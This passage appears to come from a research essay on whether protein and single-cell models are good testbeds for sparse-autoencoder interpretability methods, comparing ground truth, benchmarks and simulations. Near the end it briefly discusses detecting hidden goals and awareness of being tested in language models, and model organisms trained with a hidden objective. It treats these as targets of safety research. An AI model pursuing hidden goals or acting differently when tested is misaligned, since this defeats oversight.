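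Other design studies relied on computed scores. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* chose features using existing measurements of α-amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. Steering those features raised the predicted activity of new sequences. *MotifAE* assessed its stabilised designs from predicted structures using FoldX, a program that estimates folding energy.

Testing the binding sites proposed from f/9046 would be a good first laboratory experiment. Biochemists could mutate the proposed residues in a few glycosyltransferases and measure binding and enzyme activity. As controls, they would also need to mutate equally conserved residues elsewhere in the same proteins, because damage to any conserved residue may stop an enzyme from working. In *MotifAE*, simple conservation scores predicted which residues matter about as well as the best single feature, or better.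 The feature would therefore have to identify binding residues specifically, so that mutating the proposed sites weakens binding to the sugar carrier or magnesium and mutating the controls does not.

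## The case for biology as a testbed for interpretability methods

Biological models could be useful to interpretability researchers even if their features never lead to a laboratory discovery. In 2026 Kendiukhov argued that they may be the best real setting for testing interpretability methods, because biology has ground truth that language lacks, such as pathway databases and gene-suppression screens.

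The argument needs four premises:

1. Text offers few independent facts that could settle what a feature means.
2. Biology offers many.
3. If features match those facts, the method has found what the model represents.
4. A method that succeeds on biological models will also succeed on language models.

Kendiukhov explicitly contrasts text with biology. The claims about matching and about success carrying over to language are implicit, but without them a well-checked result in a protein model would provide little evidence about methods for language models.

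### Ground truth outside biology

Text has more checkable facts than the case for biology implies. Computer code is text, and running a program gives the value of every variable at every step, so a researcher can check a feature for "this list is empty" against the list's actual contents. Ordinary sentences also mention things whose properties are on record, such as which country a city is in.

Board games offer complete ground truth because the rules determine the whole board after each move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models that predict moves. One model had learned from 20 million random games of Othello and the other from 16 million human games of chess, in transcripts that list only the moves. Each board position can be described by 768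 yes-or-no facts in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello (two colours on 64 squares).

One score, coverage, is the best F1 that any feature reaches for each fact, averaged over the facts. The other, board reconstruction, selects features that imply a fact with a precision of at least 0.95, then uses them to fill in the boards of 1,000 new games.

| What the researchers tested | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
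|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that both trained models hold nearly complete information about the board, so missing information in the models can't explain the SAEs' coverage of about 0.5. The higher reconstruction scores suggest that many features respond to particular arrangements of pieces. When such a feature is active, it reliably indicates where a piece is, but it is inactive in most other board positions with that piece on the same square.

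Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on the usual measures (sparsity and how well the model worked with the reconstruction), but the larger ones scored better against the known facts about the board. These experiments are over two years old and the models are tiny, but researchers still use the setting. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, studies how to detect rule violations in the Othello model.

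Researchers can also get ground truth about the model itself by building a known mechanism into it. Sharkey and colleagues describe compiling a simple program into a network's weights, or training a network to follow a prescribed causal structure.

A defender of biology can argue that these settings are artificial. Othello has simple rules, and Karvonen and colleagues chose the list of board facts themselves. Swiss-Prot covers hundreds of concepts that biologists recorded for their own purposes, and models trained on natural sequences have up to tens of billions of parameters. This argument works well against board games and compiled programs, but less well against code. People also write code for their own purposes, its ground truth is exact, and the language models that researchers want to understand already process it. Text lacks ground truth for concepts such as irony or an intention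 to mislead, but biology doesn't provide it either.

### Comparing methods with imperfect labels

Biological labels are incomplete, and many come from the same sequence patterns that the models learn. Missing labels do less harm to a testbed than to a study of one feature, because a testbed only has to rank methods. If half of the true sites have no label, a feature that marks every true site and nothing else gets a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while one that marks only 60% of them gets an F1 of 0.55. Both scores are too low, but the better feature still ranks higher.

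Circular labels can reverse the ranking of methods, so that the one that found the less interesting feature scores higher. Suppose that 100 proteins contain a zinc-finger pattern and 90 of them bind zinc, while another 20 bind zinc without the pattern. If curators label proteins by the pattern, a feature that detects the pattern has an F1 of 1. A feature that detects zinc binding finds 90 of the 100 labelled proteins and 20 unlabelled ones, so its F1 is only 0.86.

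Biologists can establish facts by experiment, for example by measuring which proteins bind zinc, mutating a residue or suppressing a gene. No comparable experiment can establish whether a sentence is sarcastic. Biology therefore offers many independent facts for testing interpretability methods, but a testbed should use the experimental ones, which are a small part of biological databases.

### Facts about the world and facts about the model

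A database records facts about proteins and cells. A test of an interpretability method needs facts about the model, and the two can differ.

| | The method finds a matching feature | The method finds no matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the fact | Success | Failure of the method |
| The model does not represent the fact | False match, from the input or by chance | Correct result |

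Comparing features with a database shows researchers which known facts have a matching feature, but not which facts the model represents. Suppose a model represents 60 of 100 known facts, and a method finds features for 30 of them. Suppose also that the input alone produces matches for 8 of the other 40. The researcher counts 38 matches and 62 misses. Of the misses, 30 are the method's failures and 32 are correct, because the model does not represent those facts.

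Applying the same method to a better model, which represents 80 of the facts, raises the count to 40 + 4 = 44. A better method that finds 60% of what the original model represents gives 36 + 8, also 44. We therefore can't tell from the number of matches whether the method or the model improved. The SAE's training data also matters. Kendiukhov found more shared annotations between connected features after retraining the SAEs on several tissues, although Geneformer itself had not changed.

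In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) write that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn reusable mechanisms instead of only predictions, and they doubt that researchers can extract mechanisms from models that never learned them. As one example, they cite a study of models that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newtonian mechanics. Even a perfect interpretability method would find no law of gravity in such a model, so it would fail a benchmark based on physics textbooks.

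Posner and colleagues report clear successes in protein models and more cautionary results in single-cell models. They conclude that the main obstacle is what models learn, not how hard they are to interpret. For gene regulation, SAE features fail to match transcription factors' targets, but that can't establish this conclusion, because the SAE could also be at fault. Posner and colleagues also cite the finding that single-cell models predict the effects of gene perturbations no better than simpler baselines, which doesn't depend on any interpretability method. If the models have learned little about regulation, they are a poor place to test whether a method can find it.

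Scientists can't assume that a mechanism found in a model also exists in nature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating it as a hypothesis that still needs independent experiments.

Researchers can often test what a model represents. If a linear probe trained on one set of protein families detects a binding site in others, and fails on an untrained model, then the trained model has learned something that predicts the site. An SAE with no feature for the site has missed information available in the model. Such a probe let researchers in the Othello study attribute low coverage to the SAEs. A failed probe is less informative, since the model might represent the site in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

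### Testing for a variable inside the model

A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models that tests this directly. One task is to find the "carry" in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the schoolbook method carries a one. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. The researchers take the part of the activation thought to represent the carry in the model's run on 30 + 47 and copy it into the run on 17 + 25. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

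SAE features did no better on this benchmark than the activation's own dimensions. In one task, the variable was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice science question. Averaged over layers, swaps in Gemma-2 2B worked 54% of the time with SAE features, 63% with ordinary dimensions, and 76% with directions trained for the purpose. The SAE features scored lowest even though a learned mask chose which ones to swap, as it did for the ordinary dimensions.

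The carry was hard to find with any method. Llama-3.1 8B answered 96% of the additions correctly, but the best method averaged only 54% on the swaps, and results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a non-linear way. The first possibility has a precedent in a small transformer, described by Sharkey and colleagues, that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers worked out only afterwards.

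A correct answer doesn't show that a model uses the concepts people would use. ESM-2, for example, might predict the residues of a binding site without any variable that represents "binding site". Biologists could test for one by taking two nearly identical proteins, one with a working site and one without, and swapping the feature that supposedly represents the site between them.

### Schuster's simulations

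One study separated the model's knowledge from the SAE's performance by inventing the biology. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster generated artificial cells from known variables:

1. Each cell receives values x for 100 hidden programmes, which stand for regulators or groups of genes that work together.
2. One of three batches adds a technical shift b, so that x′ = x + b.
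3. The cell belongs to one of 40 types. Each type switches a programme on with a probability of 0.3 and off otherwise, which turns x′ into x″.
4. Each of 20,000 genes is linked to a programme with a probability of 0.1, and its expression y is the sum of its linked programmes' values in x″.

Schuster trained ordinary autoencoders on 90,000 of these cells, compressing the 20,000 expression values into between 20 and 1,000 numbers. He then used linear regression on those numbers to test what each autoencoder had retained. The regression best recovered x″ (the variables directly behind gene expression), followed in order by the cell-type pattern, the batch shift, x′ and x. Deeper and wider autoencoders reconstructed expression better but seemed to retain less about the more distant variables.

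The next step was to train SAEs on the compressed numbers and compare them with older methods: principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). The scores are the strongest correlations between any feature and each kind of variable, for an autoencoder that compresses its input to 150 numbers.

| Variable | PCA | ICA | SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
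| x″ | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| x′ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| x | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Cell-type pattern | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| Batch shift | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Schuster concludes that SAEs have no advantage over simple methods for recovering known variables, but are valuable for finding unknown features and for steering. Schuster also writes that SAEs recover x″ almost perfectly, especially with larger dictionaries. The table doesn't support that for this autoencoder, since its score of 0.74 is an average over four dictionary sizes with little spread. The negative entries are puzzling in a table of maximum correlations. If they are the correlations largest in absolute value, the SAE did best on cell-type patterns.

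The design partly explains the low scores for x. A typical programme is off in 70% of cell types, and gene expression in those cells carries no information about the programme's original value. Even a perfect method could only guess the average there, which limits the correlation to about √0.3 ≈ 0.55. ICA reached 0.50, so the autoencoder had probably retained most of what was recoverable, and the SAE's 0.19 looks like a failure of the SAE.

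This matters for the search for gene regulation in Geneformer, because a transcription factor's activity also lies upstream of the expression that the model receives. An SAE could therefore miss that activity even if the model represents it. The analogy is loose, since Schuster's autoencoders are much simpler than Geneformer and regulators' effects on real genes don't just add up. But it is a reason to try ICA and a supervised probe before concluding that Geneformer doesn't represent regulation.

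Schuster also tried to recover which genes belong to which programme, by linking each SAE feature to the genes whose expression it most resembled. The best-matching features covered 75% to 95% of a programme's genes on average, depending on the threshold for a link. This measure doesn't account for false links. The loosest threshold links a feature to about 80% of all genes, so the feature would cover about 80% of any programme by chance. The strictest threshold links a feature to about 30% of genes, so 75% coverage would be a real success unless the best-matching features are linked to nearly every gene.

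### Planted truth and natural truth

In simulations like this one, the researcher decides what there is to find. This planted truth is complete, which no biological database can be. However, the results depend on the researcher's assumptions, and three simulations differ on which SAE design works best.

| Simulation | Numbers in an activation | True variables | Features in the dictionary | Result |
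|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster, small version | 4 | 3 hidden, 5 observed | 8 to 4,000 | Plain L1 best, TopK worst |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | TopK far ahead of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | Matryoshka best |

Korznikov and colleagues got an even more lopsided result when all the true directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. Schuster's poor result for TopK is probably due in part to the settings, because k was never below 5% of the dictionary size. With 400 features, that meant at least 20 were active for data with three hidden variables.

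The third simulation is the most realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives its artificial concepts several properties that real ones probably have. Some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The dictionary is deliberately too small for all the concepts, as it probably is for a language model.

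The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, detected individual concepts with an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The simulation represents every concept as a direction in activation space, so nonlinear concepts can't explain the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test because a method that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model.

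Swiss-Prot, a source of natural truth, is incomplete and describes proteins rather than models, but nobody designed proteins to suit an SAE. A method that did well on both planted and natural truth would be more convincing than a method that did well on just one of them, because the two kinds of truth have such different weaknesses.

### From biological models to language models

The weakest part of the argument is the step from results on biological models to conclusions about language models. The small alphabets of protein and DNA models make it easier to rule out features that only detect a token, but they also remove a problem that methods for language models have to solve. SAEs on untrained models give different results in the two fields, with no Swiss-Prot matches in a shuffled ESM-2 but high interpretability scores in random language models.

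Training also differs, since most language models predict the next token, whereas ESM-2 and Geneformer fill in masked ones. Developers then train language models further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Safety researchers are especially interested in what this later training produces, such as hidden goals or awareness of being tested. Protein models have no counterpart to these, so a method's success at finding zinc fingers is weak evidence that it can find a hidden goal.

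Most objections based on these differences have reasonable replies. Evo 2 and ProGen predict the next token, and single-cell models have vocabularies of thousands of tokens. SAEs are trained only on activations, so some of their faults, such as merging concepts that occur together, should appear wherever activations have the same statistical structure. Protein models also develop induction heads much like those in language models. Sharkey and colleagues compare test models to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, and they want such models to be open, cheap to run and representative of many others. ESM-2 is open and cheap to run, but it may not be representative. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that research on small toy models may encourage methods that fail in settings relevant to safety.

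The strongest argument for testing methods in biology is that their failures should carry over to language models better than their successes. If a method can't find a concept that a probe easily detects in a protein model, where the labels are good and the alphabet is small, it is unlikely to reliably find vaguer concepts in a language model. This argument applies only when the model clearly encodes the relevant knowledge, so it doesn't cover the current results on gene regulation.

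Even among language models, a method that works on one may not work on others. Another part of *MIB* compares methods for finding circuits, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. One method, which measures the effect of each connection by replacing its activity, did best on GPT-2, with an error of 0.02 (0 is perfect, and random circuits score 0.75). On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its error was 0.49. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit for the same task, it ranked the true connections worse than random guessing did (an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44). Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain some of the inconsistency. If changing the language model can make this much difference, researchers can't assume that a method's results on proteins will hold for language.

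For hidden goals, it makes more sense to test methods on language models trained to have a known hidden objective. Researchers already train such models and test whether others can discover the objective. One drawback is that, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports, how interpretable such a model is depends strongly on how researchers trained it. But these tests at least involve the kind of property that safety researchers want to find.

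### A fair test

A fair test of biology as a testbed would combine planted and natural truth, and then check directly whether the results carry over:

1. **Plant a rule in real proteins.** Researchers could insert an invented motif into natural sequences and place a tryptophan 30 residues after each copy. They would also insert a decoy motif that has no consequence. One model would train on these sequences, and another on a version with the same tryptophans in random places.
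2. **Confirm what each model learned.** The first model should predict tryptophan after the motif but not after the decoy, and the second should do neither. This covers both rows of the table of hits and misses, because one model has the rule and the other does not.
3. **Add natural facts.** These should come from experiments, with related proteins kept together when the researchers divide the data. A fact would count only if a supervised probe detects it in unfamiliar families. This is the positive control, which shows that the model has the knowledge.
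4. **Run the four controls.** The features would have to beat shuffled labels, an untrained model, a random dictionary and single neurons.
5. **Test whether the model uses the features.** Changing the motif feature should change the predicted tryptophan, and changing the decoy feature should not.
6. **Compare the rankings.** Researchers would train the same SAE designs on the protein model and on a language model, each from several random starts, and check whether the same designs do best on both.

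The ranking step tests the premise that success carries over. *SynthSAEBench* makes this kind of comparison between artificial data and language models. In both, Matryoshka SAEs represent concepts well despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstruct well but represent concepts poorly. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers a few broad patterns, not a full ranking, and the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs.

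A comparison between biology and language would need many SAE designs. With only five, a rank correlation of 0.9 or more would occur by chance about once in 24 attempts, and anything lower would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The designs would also have to differ substantially. Chanin found that the average rank correlation between benchmarks for language models was only 0.44 even for very different SAEs, and 0.08 for SAEs that differed in a single setting.

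Biology is unlikely to predict language results better than language benchmarks predict one another, so a correlation of around 0.4 would be a good result. Distinguishing that from chance would take at least 15 SAE designs, or about 90 training runs if each design is trained from three random starts on each of the two models. This is feasible with small models. If the rankings agreed, researchers could use protein models to discard poor SAE designs before training them on large language models. If the rankings disagreed even on the most reliable benchmarks, biological ground truth would still be useful for studying biological models, but not for choosing methods for language.
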